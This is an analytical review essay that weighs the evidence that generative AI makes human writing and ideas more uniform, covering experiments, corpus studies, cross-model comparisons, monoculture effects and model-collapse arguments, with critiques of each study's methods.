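de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies, with 61 measured effects between them, that compared people working with generative AI and people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at $d = 0.334$. That means AI use raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If the scores in both conditions follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen score from the AI condition is the higher of the two about 59% of the time. Without any effect it would be 50%.

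This is a small effect, and publication bias (the tendency of journals to prefer striking results) does not explain it.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. There was no strong evidence of differences among the other three types of task: writing, visual art and open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. Defined problems have less variety to lose than open-ended tasks, but they also have fewer obvious solutions, and a model can offer the same few to everyone.

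Dolan also describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots' answers resembled one another more than the people's did.

### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

Email programs and word processors often suggest the next few words without a prompt from the user, so none of the prompting remedies apply. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested such a tool with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. All wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused, and could accept them with the tab key.

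The participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions, but the model still supplied an average of 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Essays from the same country also became more alike, though the increase was smaller.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that Indians who wrote with suggestions came 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans who wrote without them, while Americans with suggestions came 0.12 closer to Indians without them. The model's first suggestions fit this pattern, as they were always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival.

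Most people still kept to their own subject. Among the Indian participants, 3 of the 24 who wrote alone chose Christmas, as did 5 of the 36 who had suggestions, nearly the same share. Sushi appeared in three essays written with suggestions and in none written without them.

How people wrote about their subjects changed more. One participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with suggestions still mentioned lamps and fireworks, but not the goddess, and ended on "happiness and warmth". Similarly, an essay written without suggestions described a Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg and a date chutney on the side, while one written with them described a biryani with "rich flavors and spices".

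The emails are the best evidence that style changed as well as content, since a request for leave mentions neither food nor festivals. A simple classifier could tell Indian from American emails 82.9% of the time when people wrote without suggestions, but only 60% of the time when they wrote with them. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

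The study's results are less certain than they look, because Agarwal and colleagues treated every pair of essays as a separate observation, which produced almost 7,000 comparisons between countries from 118 people. They also inferred the direction of the shift from the difference between two small effects.

### What polishing removes

Many people write a draft themselves and use AI only to improve it, so the ideas are already their own. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to the style. The final version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Its best-known figure is a 21% to 50% fall in the variance of writing complexity.

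That figure comes from an experiment, not from a change in 880,000 texts. Researchers had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT was released. The models followed instructions such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar, and the researchers compared the variance before and after.

In the main results, the variance fell most when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. The one exception to the decline was when Llama 3 corrected only the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, which raised the variance from 0.0090 to 0.0111. The meaning hardly changed, and 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewritten versions were above 0.95.

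The rewriting almost certainly caused the change in the experiment, but no author could reject the edits. A writer who accepts only half of them would probably keep more of their own style.

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether polishing hides who wrote a text. They trained classifiers to guess traits of authors from their original writing, then applied the same classifiers to the rewritten versions. The table gives their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the classifier's advantage over chance that disappeared:

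| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Chance | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The average fall of about six or seven points is sizeable given how little the classifiers could tell from the original texts. However, classifiers trained on the originals rely on the clues found there. If rewriting replaced some of those clues with others, a classifier trained on polished text might do better.

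After the texts were rewritten, the classifiers also more often mistook authors for older people, men and Democrats, so the polished style resembles these groups' writing more than others'.

Sourati and colleagues then checked individual clues, and some of their conclusions are too strong. They say that rewriting removed the link between valuing loyalty and using words about friends, but the correlation only fell from 0.075 to 0.060. It was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it had disappeared. The gap between men and women in the use of negative emotion words is a better example, since it shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations.

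### More varied words, more similar ideas

People's writing, like that of the OLMo 3 Think model, can become richer in vocabulary while its ideas become more alike. Suppose three college applicants write plainly about a bakery job, a stammer and a chess club. A year later, three others use fancier and more varied words, such as "formidable obstacle", "arduous journey" and "profound challenge", but all tell the same story of learning resilience.

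*Impersonal Statements* reports this pattern in the admission essays of 83,160 college applicants. The researchers registered their plan in advance and compared essays from before and after ChatGPT's release. Word choice became more varied, but ideas and themes became more similar, especially among applicants from outside the cultural mainstream.

A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, such as different applicants or new fashions in essay coaching. Controlled experiments described in an opinion piece in To Vima, a Greek newspaper, make AI a more convincing explanation. Students uploaded admission essays from before 2022 and used AI to revise them or to write new ones. Both methods produced more varied words and less varied ideas, though revised essays stayed more distinctive than new ones.

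Some applicants' essays narrowed more than others', and the reason is less clear. The model may change unfamiliar stories more to fit a standard one, but some groups may also use it more. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) reports on a review of tens of thousands of essays at one selective college, where language became more homogeneous after 2022. If poorer applicants use AI more often, their essays could converge more even if each use affects everyone equally. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) raises a related worry that AI could give more people access to writing help while creating new gaps in how much they benefit from it.

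The difference between words and ideas helps explain a result that seems to contradict the others. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, compared about 33,000 online news articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024. They expected vocabulary to have become less diverse but found no sign of it. On two standard measures, the two years differed about as little as two halves of the same year's articles. A third measure rose from 214 to 255, which indicates more varied vocabulary.

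All three measures count how often words repeat *within* an article, so they would show high diversity even if every newspaper printed the same richly worded article. The result is therefore good evidence that individual articles have kept their vocabulary, but little evidence about whether articles have become more alike. Fitterer and colleagues themselves doubt that the measures suit the question. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the Indian participants' vocabulary also became more varied, reaching the American level, while their essays became more like the Americans'.

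### Traces in public writing

Fitterer and colleagues did find one change. Words typical of AI made up 0.23% of the text in 2018 and 0.35% in 2024. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for similar changes in news around the world.

To find out which words AI overuses, Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini complete up to 100,000 half-sentences in each language and compared the results with the journalists' own endings. In English, the verb "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Juzek set the temperature to zero, which probably exaggerates such gaps. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including unrelated ones such as Finnish, Turkish and Chinese.

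Juzek then tracked each language's 20 most overused words in actual news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%. The frequency of comparison words, which the model uses about as often as people do, fell by 4.5%. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their use rose by 89% in Romanian and fell by 33% in Persian. For the top 50 words, the average increase was 9.9%.

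The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for that. He makes no strong causal claim and does not argue that the languages are becoming more similar overall. A rare word that becomes less rare can make vocabulary more varied, so the spread of words common in AI output is better evidence that AI influences writing than that writing is becoming more uniform.

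Sourati and colleagues measured variety more directly, and this is where most of their 880,000 texts come in. They followed the variance of writing complexity month by month in Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and articles from Patch, an American local news site. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variance declined in all three, but in different ways:

- In the abstracts, it was already falling and then fell faster.
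- On Reddit, the decline after the release was gradual.
- In local news, it dropped immediately, which is hard to blame on a tool that few reporters can have been using yet.

The researchers also found that the share of texts flagged by an AI detector helped predict later changes in variance for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for local news. The positive results are fragile. The Reddit test used the previous 20 months of both series to explain each month, which is a lot to estimate from 83 months of data. The detector also flags text for being predictable, so if people started to write more conventionally for reasons unrelated to AI, it might flag more of their texts while variance fell.

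AI's influence may reach people who never use it. Juzek suggests that readers get used to AI's favourite words and then find them more acceptable. Zhang and colleagues found the same preference for the familiar in raters. Fitterer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Roemmele in which just seeing automatically generated text before writing influenced the meaning and sentence structure of what people wrote. Field data can't separate this kind of imitation from direct use of AI. However, well-known AI words may decline once people start to avoid them.

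Even a real effect could be hard to see in public writing while only some people use AI. If a share $s$ of all texts is AI-assisted, the total variance is

$$V = (1-s)V_h + sV_a + s(1-s)(m_h - m_a)^2$$

where $V_h$ and $V_a$ are the variances of unassisted and assisted texts, and $m_h$ and $m_a$ are their averages. The last term is the variance that comes from having two different styles in circulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistance halves the variance from 1 to 0.5. The total then depends on whether it also shifts the average:

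| Share of texts with AI help | Variance if the average stays the same | Variance if the average shifts by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.88 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last column, variety rises at first because the new style adds to the old ones. It falls below its original level only when more than half of all texts are written with an assistant's help. A flat trend is therefore weak evidence that assistants are harmless, at least while adoption is low.

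### After the assistant is gone

A better model would be enough to end sameness that disappears when people write alone, but habits that outlast the assistant would be harder to fix. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested for such habits in a week-long experiment with 61 students. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days, and a randomly chosen half used ChatGPT on the five days in between. Each day the students listed creative uses for an everyday object and solved a product design problem. After 30 days they listed uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT.

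Answers in the ChatGPT group became more alike while they had access, and remained slightly more alike afterwards. These are the average similarities for the task of listing uses:

| Day | Students who never used ChatGPT | ChatGPT group | Did the ChatGPT group have access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | No |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 | No |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 | No |

The benefit disappeared much faster. On day 6, the ChatGPT group's total novelty score was 39.8, compared with 14.8 for the others. A day later, without ChatGPT, the scores were 17.6 and 13.0, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. If the finding is right, some of the sameness remained after the students lost the advantage.

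There are good reasons to doubt it. The gap in similarity doubled from 0.03 on day 7 to 0.06 on day 30, whereas a habit from five days of practice should fade. A second measure, how widely the answers spread on a map of their meanings, shows almost no difference on day 7 and a clear one on day 30. The students may also have used ChatGPT on their own in the meantime. With about 30 people in each group and only one test object, a sponge, chance could explain much of the result.

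de Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of an after-effect in the studies that tested people on new tasks after they had used AI. As Dolan reports, there were few such studies, so this conclusion is tentative too.

### Which results support a causal reading

The randomised experiments are the best evidence that AI assistance makes people's work more alike. Researchers assigned the assistance at random, so differences between the writers are unlikely to explain the result. But most of these experiments cover short tasks in a single session, often with an assistant the researchers had set up in one particular way. The average effect of a third of a standard deviation applies to that kind of work, and it may be smaller for people who revise heavily or larger for people who paste in the assistant's text.

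The rewriting experiments also identify a cause, but they measure only what models do to a text without human intervention. Comparisons before and after ChatGPT's release cover real writing on a large scale, but they can't separate the effect of AI from changes in who writes, what they write about and which texts end up in the collection. The evidence is strongest for admission essays, where comparisons over time and controlled experiments support the same conclusion.

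This evidence supports a modest form of the argument's fourth step, that shared assistants pass some of their sameness on to people, though the effect on any one text is usually small. Claims that AI has already made public language much more uniform, or that the change is permanent, go beyond the evidence. To test either claim properly, researchers could give some randomly chosen schools or newsrooms an assistant for a year, withhold it from others, and then have everyone write without it.

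## Why a more varied model might not restore variety

Most experiments on AI assistance gave every writer the same model. Outside the laboratory, people can choose, and if rival models differed enough, a population that used twenty of them might write in as many ways as it did before AI. Even then, writers and companies might have reasons to settle on the common answer.

### Does switching provider help?

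For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name a tree in one word, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers. Parikh also asked for a tool (hammer, 95%), a flower (rose, 92%) and 93 other things. In 28 of the 96 cases, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

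Using single words avoids the arguments about embeddings, because two answers either match or they don't. It also allows a comparison with people. Psychologists had asked American students to list members of various categories, and Parikh took the first item on each student's list. Averaged over 20 categories, the most popular answer accounted for 36% of the students' first answers and 69% of the models' answers. Only 31% of the students began with oak, so two students picked at random would both say oak about 10% of the time, compared with about 90% for two models.

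Some of that 69% comes from models repeating themselves. To measure only the agreement between models, Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer as its single vote in each of the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people. Parikh concludes that someone who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution.

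The comparison with humans is loose, because the students wrote long lists around 2004 and the models had to give one word. The result reversed for countries, where two thirds of the students put the United States first, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

Avoiding the obvious answer doesn't help much, because the models tend to give the same alternative. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an *unusual* fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

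Longer lists of ideas show a similar pattern. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, took the main results of their creativity tests from seven of the 22 chatbots, each from a different developer. They measured the embedding distance between the answers of every two participants, so a higher number means more variety:

| Test | Seven models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Creative uses for an everyday object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
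| A chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as the people when scored individually. Telling the models to think outside the box and promising $200 for the highest score raised the first figure from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human level.

Format explains part of the gap. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word uses, the models scored 0.708 and the people 0.850, a gap about half the original size.

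They also compared five versions of Meta's Llama with the seven unrelated models. The average distance was 0.441 within the Llama family and 0.445 between models from different developers, so switching developers seemed to add almost no variety beyond switching versions. With so few models, though, the test had hardly any chance of detecting a difference. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to free models from fixed ideas. The prompts made single ideas more novel, but models from different providers stayed within a shared range, and their solutions leaned heavily towards digital technology.

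### How much of the agreement is real

Researchers disagree most about the size of the effect in longer answers, where the evidence comes from embeddings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the answers formed two visible groups, one around a river and one around a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had an AI model record what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. They did the same for answers that the original team had collected from 43 models, and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. They therefore describe the pattern as one dominant answer with a long tail of rare ones.

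Since rare metaphors already turn up, a prompt may be enough to make them more common, whereas models that only ever produced two metaphors would need retraining to produce a third. In a test with 12 topics, the strongest prompts reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

The tail is also thinner than it first looks, because much of it comes from five models that tend to list several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.9. So the correction changes the shape of the finding, but the river is as dominant as before. The leading images for most other topics would probably be less dominant, since time was among the least varied of the 12 topics.

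The more serious objection concerns the baseline of unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced it with answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief:

| Pair of answers | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 |

Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, the level that the original study treated as a sign of convergence. Answers with ideas as different as a river and a thief can therefore count as convergent. However, ordinary pairs of answers passed that level two to three times as often. A later version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale.

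Another of their measurements also needs baselines for comparison. They pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own separate range of answers, all 50 would come from one model. If all the models drew on the same range, the 50 would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models overlap but remain partly distinguishable.

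Neither study has a human baseline for these requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but dropped the pilot because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many human writers might well use the same metaphor too.

### The same idea in another house style

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, suggest that part of the dispute arises from reducing a whole text to one number. They had eight people rate pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings for meaning at only 0.42, while a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. Embeddings captured almost nothing about form, which people judged largely by lists, headings and length.

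They then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests with 25 separate measures. For each measure they calculated

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

where $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between one model's answers to the same request, $D_{\text{between}}$ is the distance between different models' answers to it, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between answers drawn at random from all requests and models. If $N$ is 1, a rival's answer is no more different than a second answer from the same model. If it is 0, the rival's answer is as different as a random one.

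| Feature | Same model | Different models | Random pair | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared sequences of words | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| How the answer opens | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| How the answer closes | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that different models' answers are similar in meaning but different in wording, but the evidence for this is uneven. The high $N$ for meaning is partly due to the random pairs, which usually don't share a topic. Wording differs between models (0.939), but it also differs between one model's repeated answers (0.837). The evidence is clearest for openings and closings, because each model tends to repeat its own and other models rarely use them.

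The same distinction helps in judging whether models are converging. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to compare models released over three years and found that the models' answers had become less diverse. Qiu and colleagues, who followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026, also found that the distance between models shrank by 10% when measured with embeddings. When measured sentence by sentence, however, the distance grew by 9.6%, and the difference in how answers close more than doubled. Most of the measures that changed show each model's answers becoming more alike and less like those of other models.

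These were mainly small models, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently. But if the pattern holds, switching provider changes the style of the output more than the ideas in it. A population using twenty different assistants could end up with twenty house styles but much less variety in ideas. The range of styles would have some value for people who worry about style, although a house style comes from a company and has little to do with where the writer comes from.

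### Monoculture with many brands

A *monoculture* exists when many people or organisations rely on the same few models, so that their results and errors coincide. Counting brands is a poor way to detect one. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that rival developers use much of the same web text (often from an archive called Common Crawl), similar architectures, the same goal of predicting the next token, and overlapping post-training methods.

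The idea comes from research on automated decisions, where shared errors are easy to count. Suppose three employers each reject 10% of good applicants by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject one good applicant in a thousand. If they all follow the same model's verdict, all three will reject one in ten, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged. Researchers in this field call the result *outcome homogenisation*. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) traces this research and predicts from it that the more researchers rely on one model, the more their choices of method will coincide.

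In writing, the shared error is more likely to be an omission. If one assistant never suggests a willow, its users can still find one in other people's work, but they may have to think of it themselves if 105 assistants rarely suggest it.

Monoculture depends partly on how people use a model. Two employers using the same software may reach different decisions if they set their own criteria and read the applications themselves, and two writers using the same assistant may write different essays if they bring different notes. But two models with different quirks can still leave out the same things.

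### When each writer gains and the group loses

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers got better ratings with AI ideas, but their stories became more alike. This could create a dilemma like the following one, which uses illustrative numbers.

There are 100 writers. Using an assistant gains a writer 3 points, through faster or better work. It also costs each of the other 99 writers 0.1, because the common stock of styles and ideas shrinks a little. Whatever the others do, each writer is 3 points better off using the assistant than not using it. So all of them adopt it, and everyone ends up with

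$$3 - 99 \times 0.1 = -6.9$$

| Writers who use the assistant | Result for each user | Result for each non-user | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | −1.0 | −69 |
| 30 | 0.1 | −3.0 | −207 |
| 50 | −1.9 | −5.0 | −345 |
| 100 | −6.9 | – | −690 |

The problem is hard to notice because the early users do well. With 30 users, each is barely better off than when they started, but anyone who stopped using the assistant would drop from 0.1 to −2.9.

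A more varied model would reduce the harm each use does to other writers. For all 100 writers to break even, the harm per use to each other writer would have to fall to 3/99, or about 0.03, a reduction of some 70%. Suppose a developer reduces it to 0.02, but the answers are slightly less polished and the user's gain falls to 2.9. If everyone used this model, each writer would end up 0.92 ahead. Yet each could gain another 0.1 by going back to the old one. If they all do, each ends up at −6.9 again, even though the more varied model is still available.

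A more varied model would fail to restore variety only where sameness doesn't harm the user. An advertiser whose slogan sounds like everyone else's may lose customers, so it has good reason to pay for a more varied tool. A job applicant with one letter to send may prefer the safe version. This concern therefore applies to some kinds of writing much more than others.

Evidence supports parts of this picture. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that when more people work with the same AI agent, individual quality rises and effort falls, but the group's work becomes less diverse. It also reports that diverse agents and more fine-grained interaction between person and agent help preserve diversity. However, a decline in diversity doesn't establish that anyone suffers a loss of 0.1. Xie and Xie expect society to lose shared knowledge and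 the capacity to innovate, and there is no obvious way to put a value on either loss.

To show that real harms have this shape, researchers would need to measure what happens to people who don't use the assistant. They could give it to 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the writers at comparable magazines, chosen at random, and track the income or readership of the rest. If non-users did worse as the share of users rose, the rate of decline would estimate the harm per user.

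That alone would not be enough, because non-users might lose readers to rivals whose work had improved. Some magazines should therefore get a uniform assistant and others a varied one of equal quality. Non-users would then face similar competition in both groups, so any extra loss of readers under the uniform assistant would come from sameness. The researchers would also have to count gains to readers, which the example leaves out.

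The effect per user may not be constant, either. A new style adds variety while few people use it, so the first users could benefit others. The harm per user might then rise with adoption, in which case a trial with 5% of writers would underestimate the harm from widespread use.

### Is consistency a business choice?

If customers want the safe version, companies have a reason to sell it. The *homogeneity-by-design* argument is that AI companies sell consistency on purpose, though there may also be technical causes. It is based on the business purpose of the products and the Tay episode rather than records of what developers decided.

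Parikh's census can test part of this claim. It scores each model in bits, by how improbable its answers are given what all the other models answered:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \text{(share of the other models' answers that match } a\text{)}$$

An answer that half the field gives scores 1 bit, and one that an eighth of the field gives scores 3 bits. A model's score is the average over all its answers. The real formula adds a small correction so that a unique answer doesn't get an infinite score.

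DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released two models built from the same base model. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, the third-highest score of all. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven. Since the base was the same, Parikh attributes the difference to what DeepSeek did afterwards. A developer can evidently make either a conventional or an unconventional model from the same base.

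The way companies run their models also affects variety. Twenty-five models in the census could answer with or without reasoning first. They averaged 1.54 bits with their default settings and 2.10 with reasoning switched off. Some services also limit the user's control. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 services, including all the Claude models and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards, returned answers as varied as before. Users of these services probably can't raise the temperature either.

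Variety also differs between products. Models tuned for personas or by hobbyist communities averaged 2.50 bits, against 1.54 for those of the leading American companies. This is what one would expect if firms adjusted consistency to suit the market.

But the extra variety came mostly from the models straying more often from their most likely answer, and less from a change in that answer. At a temperature of 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer, WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the most conventional score in the panel. DeepSeek V3.2 fell to 2.03, much closer to its sibling model's 1.48.

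Models' favourite answers seem to come from earlier in training. Parikh took about six popular answers in each category and checked how four base models ranked them. The base models already ranked the 105 finished models' favourite answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Fortier and colleagues, who also trace sameness back to base models, argue that this origin may make sameness hard to reduce through later interventions alone.

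Word frequency doesn't explain the favourites, so models aren't simply repeating the words they have seen most. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up 4 of 828 answers for a vegetable, while "carrot" made up 92%. The favourite had the highest word frequency of the answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories. A model that picked in proportion to word frequency would give the favourite 12% of the time, but the real figure was 63%. Prediction could still be the cause, because a word can be especially likely after a request to name a vegetable even if it is less common overall.

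The business explanation also covers only why each model repeats itself, not why rival companies' models give the same answers. A firm that wants a predictable product could sell a model that always answers "willow", and the world would still have some variety as long as another firm's model always answered "beech". Explaining the similarity between competing models requires something they share, such as their data, their raters' tastes or one another's output.

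So the census is good evidence that companies have considerable control over how uniform their models are, but not of their motives. A firm may choose a training recipe because it produces better code and never check how the recipe affects the trees. To show that the uniformity was deliberate, one would want evidence that a company tested a more varied version and rejected it because users found it unreliable. A cheap public test like Parikh's might be enough to change some firms if they merely haven't measured variety, but not if they have measured it and found that it doesn't sell.

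### When AI text becomes training data

Rival models increasingly share training text written by other models. Developers use such text deliberately, as example answers in post-training, and also collect it by accident from the web. Either way, a model's habits can pass to later models, and rare forms are the most at risk of being lost.

Chance alone can remove rare metaphors. If one metaphor in a thousand describes time as a healer, a sample of 1,000 metaphors has a 37% probability of containing none that do. A model that learns only from that sample may never produce the metaphor, and a successor that learns only from that model's output would then have no way to recover it.

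Systematic narrowing is faster. Suppose that people call time a healer in 10% of their metaphors, and that training and cautious sampling together halve whatever share the data contain. The first model, which learns from people, produces the healer 5% of the time. What happens next depends on how much fresh human text goes into each later round. If $h$ is the human share of the data, and $q_t$ is the healer's share in the output of model $t$, then

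$$q_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,h \times 10\% + (1-h)\,q_t\,\right]$$

| Human share of new data | 1st model | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 20% | 5% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 5% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In this simplified picture, even a modest supply of human text keeps the healer from disappearing. It doesn't restore the original 10%, because each new model still halves the healer's share. Full variety therefore requires both fresh data and a less narrow model.

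The table also assumes that the human text doesn't change. If people who write with assistants come to use the healer less, the 10% falls as well, and new text written by people can still be influenced by earlier models. Parikh points out that this feedback occurs even if no developer trains on AI output, as long as assisted writers adopt the common answer and publish it. Text from before 2022 avoids that problem but doesn't cover later events or new slang.

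How far this has happened in real products is uncertain. The word "serendipity" is a rare case that can be followed through training. Parikh asked successive versions of OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to pick a word. The base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 answers. After training on example answers, the model chose it 14% of the time, more often than any other word. The examples for using software tools, which an AI model had written, included a made-up tool that returns random words, and it returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times.

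This evidence fits together neatly, but it shows only a correlation. The later stages of training reduced the word's share to 2%, and two smaller models with similar training never picked it. The evidence from the two DeepSeek models is just as ambiguous. V3-0324, the more conformist of the two, had learned from the output of a reasoning model by the same company, which fits the theory. But V3.2's training lineage also includes AI-written reasoning, and it is among the most unconventional models in the census. So AI text does not narrow a model's output by a fixed amount, and other parts of the training can outweigh its effect.

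If the loop does damage later models, it adds another version of the writers' dilemma. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this version. In the model, people work in pairs on a joint product and share the benefit equally, so each person puts in all the effort for their own work but receives only half of the benefit it adds.

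Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaided work adds 8 and takes 3 in effort, while AI-assisted work adds 7 and takes 1.5. With the AI, the pair gets 5.5 instead of 5. The user, who receives half of what the work adds but bears all the effort, gets 2 instead of 1. If the AI then gets worse from learning from its own output, and assisted work adds only 6, the pair gets 4.5 with it and would do better without it. But the user still gets 1.5 with the AI and only 1 without, and so keeps using it. The user has a reason to stop only when assisted work adds less than 5.

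In the paper's analysis, AI helps individuals at first and then reduces social welfare for the most important types of task. This result depends on performance falling as AI text spreads. Developers have a strong interest in preventing that, and they can filter their data or pay for human writing. Their interest is weaker when the loss doesn't show up as wrong answers, because a company that would notice its model getting worse at arithmetic may not notice that the model has stopped describing time as a healer.

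### Could sameness make ideas easier to combine?

The arguments so far treat the loss of variety as harmful, but *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) proposes that a period of sameness could lead to more novelty later. It starts from the common view that new ideas are mostly recombinations of old ones. Specialists in different fields often can't combine their ideas because they don't understand each other's language. If AI rewrites everything in a plain, standard form, ideas lose some of their local character but spread more easily between fields.

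In the first part of the theory, the "AI Prism", models compress the range of expression, and users make this worse by accepting fluent answers without checking them. In the second, the "Paradoxical Bridge", the standardised results cross from one field to another. AI also does much of the summarising and sorting, which leaves people free to look for connections. Ghafouri gives the example of an architect in Seoul who can fit a support system from Berlin into a new design because both designs follow the same conventions. The printing press similarly standardised texts and gave scientists a shared foundation.

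Standardisation could increase novelty if it makes ideas from different fields easier to combine without eliminating too many of them. Suppose two fields have 100 ideas each, and people can understand both halves of only 1% of the 10,000 possible pairs. That leaves 100 usable combinations. If standardisation halves the ideas in each field but makes 10% of the pairs understandable, 250 of the 2,500 remaining pairs are usable. If it leaves only 10 ideas in each field, the same 10% gives just 10 usable pairs. Ghafouri likewise expects moderate standardisation to help and extreme standardisation to destroy the material that people would combine.

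Ghafouri predicts a U-shaped curve, in which diversity first falls and novelty later recovers. The recovery requires people to act as curators, who set the goals, compare several outputs and pick out connections that the model has missed. Where people accept whatever the model gives them, he expects novelty to decline and stay low.

Ghafouri offers no new data, but he does say that his theory would be wrong if novelty fell after widespread adoption and never recovered, or if it rose at once with no dip. An immediate rise would be easy to recognise, but a permanent fall would not, because he does not specify how long the delay before recovery should last, and a decade of decline could still be the bottom of the U.

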